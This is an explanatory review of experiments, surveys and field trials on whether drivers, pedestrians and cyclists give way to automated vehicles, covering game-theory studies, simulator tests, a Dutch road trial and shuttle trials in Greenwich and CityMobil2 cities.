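People who meet repeatedly can share the burden of giving way by taking turns. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested what happens to this habit when technology removes the danger. Pairs of people controlled small robot cars over the internet, driving towards each other on a single-lane track for ten rounds. The sooner participants reached the far end, the more they earned, up to $1.50 a round. Leaving the road to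 let the other car through cut a car's speed by 75%.

Two drivers do better by taking turns to swerve than by both swerving every time. If a driver gains *b* from an unobstructed run and loses *c* by swerving, they average *b* − *c*/2 each per round when they take turns, but only *b* − *c* when both always swerve. Yet pairs who drove manually and couldn't communicate took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. This rose to 24.7% when they could send "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" An AV with nobody on board normally doesn't thank other drivers, so it may miss out on some of this goodwill.

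Some pairs had automatic steering that swerved at the last moment to avoid a head-on crash. Driving straight was then at least as good as swerving, whatever the other driver did, which turned the game of chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody took turns any more, even when they could send messages. Participants acted purely in their own interest 79% of the time, compared with 14% in manual driving. In another experiment, Shirado and colleagues switched off the automatic steering halfway through, and drivers did not become significantly more willing to give way.

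Automatic braking, by contrast, raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 35% to 49% among pairs who couldn't send messages. It stopped the car but left the driver to decide who should go first. Shirado and colleagues think the effect depends on whether the technology supports or replaces people's decisions.

The drivers in this experiment faced other people, and both drivers in a pair had the same equipment. But someone facing an AV that always avoids a collision has similar protection, since they can drive straight at it without crashing. They also have more to gain, because only the AV loses time when it gives way, whereas both cars swerved and lost time with automatic steering.

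Despite the reduced courtesy, drivers with automatic steering finished 2.5 seconds sooner on average than those who drove manually. They were no more satisfied with their partners, and participants in general were happier with partners who gave way to them.

### What drivers say they would do

In *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic*, Zhang, Awad and colleagues (2024) surveyed drivers online about traffic scenes based on the games. Some scenes were versions of chicken, and others were public goods games, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each person does better by leaving it to the others. They varied whether the other vehicle was an AV, whether it drove aggressively or conservatively, and how much time pressure the driver was under.

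Drivers were less cooperative towards vehicles that drove conservatively, and the effect was stronger for AVs and in the chicken scenes. But only drivers whose own style was moderate, rather than aggressive or conservative, cooperated less with AVs than with human drivers. *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles* (2023), an earlier paper from the project, also found that the effect of facing an AV depended on the driver's own style.

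These results fit the game-of-chicken argument better than the idea that people don't care about machines. Drivers mostly took advantage of cautious driving, whereas a lack of obligation alone should have made most of them cooperate less with AVs of any kind. Caution may matter more in an AV because drivers see it as a fixed rule, while a cautious human might lose patience and go.

Similarly, the driving simulator study *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that drivers were more likely to exploit conservative AVs, and that aggressive drivers were less cooperative. Drivers insisted on their right of way more often in head-on encounters, which most resemble the original game of chicken.

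### Reasons to wait anyway

Millard-Ball's argument assumes that people can tell which cars are automated. *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, an article on the car website The Drive, reported that he recognised they might not be able to. AVs will arrive gradually, and a pedestrian who isn't sure whether a car is automated may wait to check that it has noticed them.

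With the invented figures, if half the cars on a street are AVs and look like the rest, the average chance that a car doesn't stop is about 0.5%, which is still too high for the pedestrian to go first. The pedestrian would do better to go first only once about 61% of the cars were AVs. Robotaxis (AVs that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel) often have conspicuous sensors and company markings, so they may be less protected by looking like other cars. But in the hidden-driver studies by Harkin, Berge and their colleagues, most road users did not notice that a car seemed to have no driver.

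Distrust has a similar effect, because pedestrians act on the risk they perceive. Someone who thinks there's a 2% chance that the AV's sensors will miss them should wait, even if the real figure is 0.01%. They should also wait if the AV is too close to stop. However good its software, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 needs about 14 metres to brake to a halt.

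People can't easily learn the true figure from experience, either. Someone who steps out in front of ten cars a day would meet one that fails to stop about every ten days if the chance is 1%, and about every three years if it is 0.01%. Few people would run that test, so most will rely on habit, which for pedestrians means letting cars go first, and on what they hear about AVs. Reputations can change, though. The Register (2016), a technology news site, reported Millard-Ball's argument that people already know AVs will defer to them or will find out by meeting them. If so, studies of people who have never met an AV will underestimate how often they eventually go first.

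Fear of blame should also make people wait. A driver who takes an AV's right of way and causes a crash has still broken the rules, and the AV's cameras may have recorded it. The manufacturer's liability makes the AV more likely to stop, but it doesn't excuse the other driver. Blame is a weaker deterrent when nobody has priority, such as where a road narrows on both sides, or when the AV brakes in time to avoid a crash.

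Whether distrust makes people wait depends on what happens if neither side yields. Someone who doubts that the other will yield should give way in a game of chicken, where the two would otherwise crash, but has no reason to in a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers disagree about which game traffic resembles. Karpus and colleagues (2025) describe two cars squeezing past a broken-down lorry as a prisoner's dilemma, because if both push on, they only have to brake and lose time. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) likens lane changes to both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Chicken is probably the better model for a pedestrian in front of a fast car, and the prisoner's dilemma for drivers edging forward in a queue. Distrust should therefore make people more likely to give way to AVs on fast roads than in slow traffic.

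### From money games to real roads

Players in the money games risk much less than people do on a road. In the 2021 chicken game, the worst result was earning no points. A player who cared only about their own points should have refused to cooperate unless they thought there was at least a 60% chance that their partner would refuse too. In the invented crossing example, that threshold is 0.4%. Most participants therefore had a selfish reason not to cooperate with anyone, and those who did cooperate were mostly being generous or cautious. On a fast road, danger makes people wait whether or not they are generous. The games are more likely to predict behaviour at low speeds, such as when someone wants to join a queue of traffic.

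In most of the games, players also can't see each other's choices until it's too late to respond, while drivers can watch each other slow down. The trust game is closer to traffic in this respect, since the second player already knows that the first has cooperated, much like a driver who sees an AV brake to make room. In the second player's role, Americans treated people and machines most differently, with 75% cooperating with a person and 34% with an AI agent.

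An AV may also be carrying someone, whereas the AI agents in the 2025 comparison did not earn points for anyone. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested whether it matters that a person benefits. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for another participant, who kept the earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated when ChatGPT decided, and 56% when the other participant did. People cooperated less when ChatGPT decided even though a real person would lose out, which suggests that a passenger in an AV may not get the same courtesy as a driver.

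In the same experiment, participants who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding were as cooperative as those who knew they were facing a person. If drivers behave the same way, AVs that look like ordinary cars should get the same courtesy as other cars. Dvorak and colleagues also found that people considered the AI less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, whereas Karpus and colleagues' participants expected about as much cooperation from AI as from humans. It's therefore unclear how much of the lower cooperation with machines comes from distrust and how much from feeling no obligation to them.

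A more realistic setting can change the results. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, had 240 people play the driving game with either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Those with physical cars had fewer conflicts and took turns more, but this advantage faded when the cars had automatic steering. Games on a screen may therefore understate how considerate people are to each other. It is unknown whether they also understate how considerate people are to AVs, because every participant was facing another person.

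The games are better evidence that people can feel less obliged to a machine than of how often drivers will act on that feeling. The two explanations are also hard to separate in real traffic. For example, drivers cut in closer ahead of Waymo's robotaxis than ahead of human drivers, but this might be because they trust the brakes or because they don't mind making a machine brake. A better test would keep the AV's movements the same and vary whether a passenger is visible. If drivers gave way more often when they could see someone inside, trust in the brakes couldn't explain the difference.

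## Do drivers let automated vehicles go first in surveys and experiments?

In a 2024 driving-simulator experiment, 62 drivers met human drivers and three kinds of AV, which drove conservatively, aggressively or much as a person would. They gave way more often to human drivers than to any of the AVs. They also took longer to brake when giving way to an AV than to a human driver, and came closer to the AV when they didn't give way.

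This is some of the stronger evidence that drivers are less considerate towards AVs, because participants had to act rather than say what they would do. But the results count somewhat against the idea that drivers push ahead because they know an AV will stop. If that were the main reason, drivers should have given way more often to the aggressive AV than to the conservative one, yet there was no significant difference between the three kinds of AV. Perhaps drivers felt little obligation to give way to any AV, however it drove. They may also not have met each kind often enough to learn what it would do, and with 62 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In Zhang and colleagues' driving games, drivers did take more advantage of cautious vehicles, especially cautious AVs.

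The AV's driving style did affect how quickly drivers braked. They braked soonest for the conservative AV and latest for the aggressive one, perhaps because they resented the aggressive AV or needed more time to work out what it would do. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), drivers in virtual reality had better experiences with an AV that responded to them than with one that always or never gave way.

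Other researchers have found anything from a clear difference between AVs and human drivers to none at all.

### Making room for an AV

Most drivers say they would let an AV into their lane. Li, Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues (2023), in *Yield or not to yield?*, asked 465 drivers in Australia and 373 in China to imagine driving to work on a two-lane, one-way road. An AV ahead of them in the other lane signals to move into theirs. They don't have to slow down for it, so letting it in is a courtesy. The table shows how many said they were "likely" or "extremely likely" to respond in each way. They rated each response separately, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

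| Response to the AV | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and give way | 77% | 95% |
| Keep the same speed and ignore the indicator | 17% | 8% |
| Accelerate to pass before it changes lane | 14% | 11% |

Li and colleagues didn't ask the same questions about a human driver, so these figures can't show whether drivers treat AVs worse. The closest comparison is a question about how often participants give way in this situation in ordinary traffic. About 74% of the Australians and 84% of the Chinese said they did so often or nearly all the time. Frequency isn't the same as likelihood, but the comparison gives no sign that drivers would be less willing to make room for an AV.

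The Australian drivers were more willing to give way if they were women, were older, drove fewer hours a week or trusted AVs, and less willing if they reported driving aggressively. The percentages below are approximate because they come from applying the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model to a driver who is average in every other respect.

| Australian drivers compared | Chance of saying they would give way |
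|---|---|
| A man and a woman | 73% and 81% |
| Aged 25 and aged 65 | 73% and 84% |
| Trust in AVs of 2 out of 7 and 6 out of 7 | 69% and 82% |
| Drives aggressively "occasionally" and "never" | 68% and 83% |

In China, age and sex made no detectable difference to drivers' willingness to give way. This may be because nearly everyone said they would give way, and because more than 80% of the Chinese participants were between 21 and 40. Chinese drivers who reported more aggression or more driving errors were less willing to give way, and those with a favourable attitude to AVs were more willing. The two countries' samples also differed a lot in education and driving experience, so the difference in willingness between them may not be cultural.

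Some of the drivers who wouldn't let the AV in may be inattentive rather than hostile. Australians who reported more lapses, such as misreading signs, were more likely to say they would ignore the AV's indicator. Lapses didn't predict whether they would speed up to block it, but aggressive driving did. In China, drivers who made more errors were more likely both to ignore the AV and to speed up.

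The respondents who trusted AVs most were the most willing to let one in. This fits poorly with the game-of-chicken argument, in which people who are confident that an AV will stop have the most reason to go first. The questionnaire may have measured general goodwill towards AVs as well as confidence that they will stop. Older Australians are an exception, because they trusted AVs less than younger Australians did but were more willing to make room for them.

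### Surveys with little or no difference

Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, compared AVs with human drivers. She surveyed 600 drivers from the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, of whom 399 answered the questions about right of way. They saw diagrams of a two-lane road with an obstruction blocking either their own lane or the oncoming vehicle's. The oncoming vehicle was either an AV or had a human driver. Participants rated ten statements about what they would do or feel, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

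Only one of the ten statements showed an overall difference between AVs and human drivers. Participants agreed more with "I would keep driving, because it is my right of way" when facing an AV (2.73 on average) than when facing a human driver (2.38). Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so participants tended to disagree with the statement in either case. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with ten statements tested. But the type of vehicle made no difference when Wong asked whether they would refuse to slow down for the blocked vehicle, or help it if doing so was little trouble.

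There were also two small differences within individual countries, each about 0.13 points. British drivers felt more strongly that a blocked human driver should signal to be let out than that a blocked AV should. Hong Kong drivers were more annoyed when an AV didn't let them out than when a human driver didn't. Drivers in neither country were consistently kinder to AVs.

In *Please, Go Ahead! Fostering Prosocial Driving with Sympathy-Eliciting Automated Vehicle External Displays* (Sahin Ippoliti, Trilck and colleagues, 2023), 90 people watched videos of traffic encounters online. They too responded to an AV without an external display in the same way as to a car with a human driver. Those who didn't give way justified it by citing the rules on priority.

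By contrast, the British drivers whom Youssef and colleagues surveyed said they would be less willing to wait for an AV at a narrow passage. The results may differ because neither driver had priority there, whereas the vehicle in the clear lane had the right of way in Wong's diagrams. Drivers who follow a right-of-way rule have little reason to care who or what is driving the other vehicle, but their attitude to it can matter more when no rule applies.

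Few of Wong's participants are likely to have encountered an AV either. She suggests that they could draw only on their experience with other drivers, and may have imagined the AV behaving similarly. She also let them decide whether anyone was sitting in it.

### Pulling out in front of an AV

If people count on an AV's brakes, they should accept smaller gaps in front of one.

*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), by the British transport research company TRL, reports an early simulator test of this idea with 60 drivers. Before the main drives, TRL gave them an information sheet explaining that AVs avoid risks and obey traffic law. It also showed them how to recognise an AV by its roof sensor. In fact, AVs and human-driven vehicles moved identically.

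In one task, participants waited at a give-way line while 20 vehicles crossed in front of them at 20 mph. The gaps between the vehicles grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. Participants seemed about as likely to pull out in front of an AV as in front of any other vehicle. AVs made up 18% of the vehicles they pulled out in front of when 20% of the traffic was automated, and 82% when 80% was.

Participants did accept slightly smaller gaps when there were more AVs in the traffic, averaging 4.42 seconds rather than 4.62, a difference of less than two metres at 20 mph. Oddly, the gaps they accepted directly in front of AVs were no smaller than those in front of human-driven vehicles. Having more AVs around may have made people a little bolder in general, or the difference may be due to chance, since it was only just statistically significant and TRL made many comparisons. TRL points out that participants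 chose which vehicle to pull out in front of, which made the comparison between vehicle types less sensitive.

The other task gives more of a hint that people take advantage of AVs. Participants had to overtake a slow car on a dual carriageway, either by pulling out in front of a vehicle approaching in the next lane or by waiting for it to pass. They pulled out in 36 of 240 drives (15%) when that vehicle was an AV and in nine of 120 (7.5%) when it was human-driven. Four people accounted for 19 of those 45 manoeuvres. Without them, the rates are about 10% and 4%, based on only 26 manoeuvres. TRL considered the numbers too small for a statistical test.

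Participants' comments help explain why so little changed. Most said they looked at the size of the gap and the speed of the traffic, and some noticed what kind of vehicle it was only after it had passed. One woman trusted the human drivers more, but another looked for AVs at the junction because she felt she could pull out into a smaller gap. A few said they would choose to pull out in front of an AV if they were in a hurry.

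Hurry seems to affect whether drivers let AVs go first. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) cites a German simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues (2019), in which 17 drivers under time pressure at a junction were more likely to accept a gap in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. Drivers were also short of time in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, a simulator study from 2022. The researchers told them that the AVs drove defensively, and measured their brain activity with near-infrared light. Brain activity differed depending on whether drivers faced an AV or a person, but their behaviour differed only in part. Drivers may therefore weigh the choice differently for an AV even when they act the same way.

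### A "self-driving" car on a Dutch road

In July 2020, Soni and colleagues ran an experiment on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands rather than in a simulator. Eighteen men sat in their own parked cars while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each man held up a hand and lowered it at the last moment at which he would still have pulled out ahead of the Prius. For safety, the men didn't actually pull out.

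In some runs, the Prius had a fake sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver sat in plain view every time, but in the "self-driving" runs he held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands less visible. Participants had seen pictures of both versions beforehand, and all said they could tell them apart.

Participants indicated significantly smaller gaps when they thought the Prius was driving itself, even before the researchers told them anything about how it drove. Before the last three "self-driving" runs, about half the participants read that the vehicle could fully detect its surroundings and "tends to avoid risks by driving very safely". The others read that it couldn't always detect its surroundings, which sometimes led to unsafe situations.

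The reassuring message reduced the gap further, from an average of 8.8 seconds to 7.6. At 40 km/h, that lets the car get about 14 metres closer. After the warning, the average barely changed, from 6.7 seconds to 6.5. Participants said they weren't worried, because someone was sitting in the car and could take over. The effect of the reassuring message is less certain than it looks, because the two groups had only nine and eight people, their average gaps were already far apart before the messages, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant either before or after.

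In the part of the experiment that involved real driving, participants also followed and overtook the Prius. After reading the reassuring message, they pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the "self-driving" car on average, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had read nothing. But the label did not significantly change how closely they followed the car or how much room they left beside it.

Soni and colleagues point out that participants took advantage of the AV only when it was behind them or approaching, so that it would have to brake. This fits the idea that drivers rely on an AV's brakes. It doesn't rule out a lack of respect, because even drivers who care nothing for the AV have good reason not to follow it too closely or squeeze past it, which would put them in danger too.

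Participants who trusted the AV more indicated smaller gaps (correlations of about −0.34 among the more aggressive drivers and −0.37 among the rest). The correlations were almost as strong for the human-driven car, at about −0.33 and −0.32, so people who trust other vehicles may leave less room in front of them, whoever is driving. In the Australian result, trust was instead associated with letting the AV in. Trust can reasonably lead to both kinds of behaviour, since a driver who thinks an AV is competent may be happy to let it in or to pull out ahead of it.

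### Which drivers take advantage?

Before there was much evidence either way, people were predicting that competitive drivers would exploit AVs. *Autonomous Vehicles Negotiating a Place on the Road* (Tennant, Howard and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of about 12,000 drivers in 11 European countries. The London School of Economics' consulting arm did the work for the tyre maker Goodyear. One British participant in the accompanying focus groups predicted that AVs would stop, so "you're going to mug them right off". Others thought that human drivers might respond to well-behaved AVs by driving better.

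In the survey, drivers with a "combative" view of the road were more open to AVs than cooperative drivers. About a quarter of respondents said they at least sometimes forced their way into a merging queue, and 64% of these were in the top half for openness to AVs. Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may see AVs as easier to deal with than people. This is a guess about motives, because openness to AVs covers views about safety, technology and driving in general, and doesn't show which drivers would give way to an AV.

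A later survey asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea more directly about their intentions (Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, as summarised by Li and colleagues). Drivers were more likely to say they would behave aggressively towards AVs than towards other human drivers. Like the 2016 survey, this one recorded what people expected to do when very few of them could have met an AV in traffic.

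Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, tested whether driving style affects how drivers interact with automated vehicles (AVs). They used a questionnaire to select 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers in the United States. Because of COVID-19, participants watched recordings from a driving simulator online instead of using it in person. AVs were purple and human-driven cars were blue, and the researchers announced which kind was coming.

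Participants first watched six clips from behind another vehicle, in which the AV tended to make more cautious decisions than the human driver. They then watched four clips that stopped just before it was clear what the other vehicle would do. In one, for example, they had to choose between turning left ahead of an oncoming vehicle and waiting for it to pass. Aggressive drivers were more likely to choose the aggressive option against an AV than against a human driver, while defensive drivers' choices did not differ between the two.

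Aggressive drivers may have acted out of irritation as well as calculation. In the clips where they followed another vehicle, both aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious and less comfortable behind an AV. They were also more likely to want to do something other than follow, such as overtake or sound the horn. A driver who has been stuck behind an overcautious AV may push in front of the next one out of annoyance, whether or not they expect it to brake.

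The pattern needs repeating because each group had 12 people. The driving-games survey by Zhang and colleagues didn't reproduce it, since only moderate drivers treated AVs worse. The lane-change survey can't confirm or rule out the pattern, because the aggressive drivers who were less willing to make room for an AV are probably less willing to make room for anyone.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what drivers knew about the AV, how easily they could recognise it and what they stood to gain or lose.

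| Study | What drivers knew about the AV | What was at stake | Did they treat the AV worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong | That it was an AV, but not how it would drive | Nothing | On one statement out of ten |
| TRL | That AVs avoid risks and have a sensor on the roof | A simulated crash, with no reason to hurry | Not clearly at the junction, possibly when overtaking |
| Ma and Zhang | Which vehicles were AVs, and that they had driven cautiously in earlier clips | Nothing | Aggressive drivers did |
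| Soni and colleagues | That it was "self-driving", and for half of them that it was very safe | Nothing when indicating gaps, a real collision when overtaking | They indicated smaller gaps and, once reassured, pulled in closer |

Telling drivers that AVs are careful is neither necessary nor sufficient to change their behaviour. TRL told all its participants this and found little effect, while Soni and colleagues found smaller gaps even before they had told anyone. The reassuring message seems to have strengthened the effect, but it may also have exaggerated it. Participants who have just read that a car is very safe can easily guess what the researchers are looking for when asked to show how close they would let it come. This is a bigger worry when the response measured is a hand signal than when it is an overtaking manoeuvre at 60 km/h.

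Drivers also have to notice the AV in time. The clearest differences come from experiments that made the AV obvious with a sticker, a colour or an announcement. Some of TRL's participants recognised AVs only after they had passed, too late to affect their decision. But recognising the AV isn't enough. In the simulated bottleneck used by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the lane-change survey), the announced label made no difference to drivers' ratings. Soni and colleagues also cite a motorway simulation by Fuest and colleagues (2020), in which clearly marking AVs made no difference to how people drove around them.

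What drivers stand to gain probably explains more. Under the game-of-chicken argument, only people who want to go first but are put off by the danger should treat an AV differently. TRL's participants had an average age of 48, scored high for patience and care, and had no reason to hurry, so it isn't surprising that they mostly waited. The drivers in Trende and colleagues' experiment were short of time, and they went first more often in front of AVs. In the narrow-passage survey, being in a rush was also among the things that most reduced people's willingness to wait. An experiment that gives drivers no reason to hurry will therefore tend to underestimate how much they exploit AVs.

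The lack of danger may bias experiments in the other direction, because people in a simulator may rely on an AV to brake when they wouldn't on the road. In most of these experiments, the AV drove exactly like the human-driven car, or a professional was secretly driving it. That is the right way to isolate the effect of the label, but it removes one reason to be careful around real AVs, that they may do something unexpected.

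In a simulator experiment, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) compared motorway merges between two human drivers with merges between a driver and an AV that made its own decisions. In the on-ramp trials, the merging vehicle went in front less often when an AV was involved. Drivers generally felt safe less often after meeting the AV, and several described its behaviour as less predictable or harder to interpret. Collisions were also more frequent with AVs, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers need more time to understand what an AV is doing when they merge.

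This single experiment tested only one way of controlling an AV, and drivers might have been bolder around a smoother one. But it shows that people can also become more hesitant around an AV, which earlier researchers were less likely to see because they were looking for bullying.

Average results can hide opposite reactions. In a Chinese car-following test by Zhao and colleagues (2020), summarised by Soni and colleagues, drivers who believed in AVs followed one more closely than they followed a human driver. Sceptics kept further back from the AV, and neutral drivers kept the same distance behind both. The test had only ten drivers, but a larger group with equal numbers of believers and sceptics would show no difference on average, even though most of its members had changed how they drove. The same may have happened on the Dutch road, where half of the participants followed the "self-driving"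 Prius more closely than the ordinary one and half followed it less closely, although random variation would produce much the same split.

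## Do pedestrians and cyclists wait for automated vehicles in trials?

In most trials, pedestrians have treated AVs much like other vehicles or been slightly warier of them. The main exceptions are slow shuttles, which pedestrians often walk in front of, and a virtual reality game whose players knew that the AVs would always stop. Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to walk out in front of AVs, but they have more to lose than drivers if one fails to stop. Researchers have studied cyclists much less. In an experiment with about 1,000 cyclists, they were more willing to give up their right of way to an AV than to an ordinary car.

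### Crossing in front of a car with no driver

*Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, 2017) tested whether pedestrians on a closed road in Delft would accept smaller gaps in front of an AV. Each participant faced both an ordinary car and one that seemed to drive itself. For the latter, the front passenger steered with a joystick while someone sat in the driver's seat without driving, sometimes reading a newspaper. In some trials the car had signs on its roof, or on its bonnet and sides.

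None of this significantly changed the smallest gap in which participants would cross, or how stressed they said they felt. Most of them believed the car was driving itself at least some of the time, so they hadn't overlooked the automation.

Participants thought that the car's appearance did affect them. They said in interviews that they had taken the signs and the newspaper into account (Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues, 2018, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*). *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* (Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker, 2020) reports that they also felt somewhat less secure when the AV was approaching. Vlakveld and colleagues suggest that crossing the road is so routine that people judge the gap as usual, even when they feel uneasy. If so, asking pedestrians how they feel about AVs is of limited use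 in predicting their behaviour.

The Delft result doesn't rule out a small effect. Winter, Rice and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Pedestrians' Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that participants couldn't always read the signs. They also describe a 2017 study by Lundgren and colleagues in which pedestrians became less willing to cross if the driver's seat was empty, or if the person in it was on the phone or reading a newspaper. People didn't become bolder in either the Delft study or Lundgren's. Both suggest that an inattentive driver bothers pedestrians, but it made them less willing to cross only in Lundgren's.

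The Delft participants knew they were in an experiment. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) surprised people on the Stanford University campus in California. Their driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat, with see-through fabric around the head, and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car had fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". It drove up to a crossing at a car park exit just as a pedestrian was about to step out, and on another day it circled a roundabout busy with cyclists. In an earlier paper on the method, also called *Ghost driver* (2015), the researchers reported that the trick convinced more than 80% of participants.

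The 2016 study covered 67 people. Pedestrians said they had seen no driver, but they dealt with the car smoothly when it drove normally. The encounters stopped going smoothly on the second day, when the driver imitated a faulty detection system by approaching faster, stopping later and then moving forward briefly as the pedestrian was about to cross.

This is good evidence that pedestrians can manage without a driver's glance or wave. It is weak evidence of whether they take advantage of AVs, because there was no ordinary car for comparison and the pedestrians had the right of way at the crossing, so any car had to stop for them.

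Other hidden-driver studies have recorded both hostility and politeness. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) cites one in which some people obstructed the car, out of playful curiosity or aggression, and some deliberately stepped in front of it. But when Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) put a car with no visible driver on British streets for *I, AV*, some pedestrians gestured to it, apparently to show that they wanted to cross or to thank it. This may be pure habit, but it means that some people extend ordinary courtesies to a car even when they can see no driver.

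### Walking in front of the Greenwich pods

In 2018, four electric pods carried passengers along a path by the Thames in Greenwich, London. Each had "driverless" written on its body and travelled at about 15 km/h, with a steward inside who could take over. Pedestrians and cyclists shared the path, which had previously been free of motor vehicles. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) combined a survey of 267 people who lived or worked in the borough with observations of 330 encounters with the pods.

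At a T-junction with no marked crossing, the researchers watched 66 pedestrians who arrived as a pod was approaching. Of these, 11% waited for it to pass, 48% crossed in front of it, and 41% set off before it had passed but walked behind it. Hulse compared their behaviour with published figures for human-driven vehicles.

| Pedestrians' behaviour | In front of the pods | In front of human-driven vehicles (earlier studies) |
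|---|---|---|
| Didn't wait for the vehicle to pass | 89% | 60–65% |
| Were inattentive | 17% | 42% |
| Stepped out, then hesitated | 15% | 41% |
| Sped up while crossing | 9% | 21–32% |
| Gestured or spoke to the vehicle or driver | 0% | 3–4% |

Going by the table, pedestrians were bolder around the pods than in the earlier studies, and not because they had failed to notice them. But the earlier studies took place elsewhere, with faster traffic. Hulse had no figures for human-driven vehicles at the same junction, so it's impossible to tell whether people were responding to the automation or to the pods' lower speed.

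Speed could easily explain the difference. Hulse counted a gap of 10 metres or less as unsafe, because an average adult needs about 2.6 seconds to cross the pod's lane, and the pod, travelling at 15 km/h, covers 10.8 metres in that time. About 17 of the 66 pedestrians (26%) crossed in front of a pod this close. A car at 50 km/h covers 36 metres in the same 2.6 seconds. The pod can also stop in little more than a metre of hard braking on a dry road, and a collision at its speed would be less severe. Many people would probably also cross in front of a human-driven vehicle this slow.

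People gave way much more often when they met a pod on the path itself. When it approached head-on, 95% moved over, and when it approached from behind, 73% did. People in groups were less likely to move than people on their own. Most went to the open, riverside edge, away from the construction hoarding on the other side, which Hulse takes as a sign that they were uncomfortable and wanted more room.

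Some of these people may already have been at the side. An earlier report on the trial, Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*, counted both keeping to the open side and moving there as "yielding". With no pods around, 46% of people kept to one side or the other. Still, the increase from 46% to 95% suggests that about half of those who met a pod head-on made room for it.

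One man instead stayed in front of a pod after noticing it behind him and made it follow him slowly, then swore or shouted at it, gestured aggressively and let it through. Hulse describes only this one of the 264 encounters on the path as a deliberate obstruction, though another man made a pod stop by pressing his face to its window in apparent delight.

### Why the Greenwich survey and observations differ

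Before the trial, the survey participants rated the risk of injury to various road users from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). They thought pedestrians would be in about as much danger around AVs as around ordinary vehicles. This contradicts the first step in Millard-Ball's argument, that pedestrians will feel safer around AVs. It also contradicts an earlier UK survey, cited by Hulse, in which people thought AVs would be safer for pedestrians.

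Nearly nine in ten of the pedestrians at the junction didn't wait, even though people who feel no safer around AVs shouldn't be more willing to walk in front of them. Hulse explains this by arguing that any initial boldness faded as people crossed. Some hurried, and many gave up on crossing in front of the vehicle and went behind it. She concludes that the evidence doesn't support Millard-Ball's prediction.

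That conclusion is stronger for the path than for the junction. At the junction, a larger share of people didn't wait than in the earlier studies. Millard-Ball would expect this, though the pods' low speed may be the reason. The survey can't settle the matter, because its respondents were different people, asked about AVs in general traffic before the pods were running. Someone could reasonably think AVs are dangerous on a main road and still walk in front of a small pod that is barely faster than a jogger.

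Differences in delay and effort may also explain why people went first at the junction but gave way on the path. Waiting for a pod takes several seconds, while moving a metre to one side takes almost no time or effort.

Attitudes were more favourable among people who had used or met the pods. The earlier report on the trial compared 916 people across the UK, surveyed beforehand, with 65 trial participants. Among the participants, 84% were positive about AVs and 11% were uncertain, compared with 43% and 46% in the earlier survey. However, 57 of the 65 participants had ridden in a pod, and people who volunteer to ride in a driverless pod probably like the idea already.

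### Narrow streets and overtaking cars

The layout of the street also affects who makes room for a shuttle. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and Fox (2019) analysed 22 hours of video from CityMobil2, a European project that ran automated shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Pedestrians and cyclists left the shuttles as much space as they could. Where the street was too narrow for that, some took more risks. Cyclists in particular rode close beside a shuttle instead of waiting for it to pass.

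This makes it hard to infer people's attitudes to AVs from where they walk or ride. A cyclist who squeezes past a shuttle on a narrow street may have kept well clear of it a minute earlier. Hulse also notes that the CityMobil2 analysis found no evidence that people changed course or stopped to give the shuttles priority. But that analysis combined crossing with passing, and in Greenwich people behaved in opposite ways in those two situations. In a small German study from 2019, which Hulse summarises, people left an AV about as much room as an ordinary vehicle. Some stepped onto the grass for it, but others refused to move when it came up behind them.

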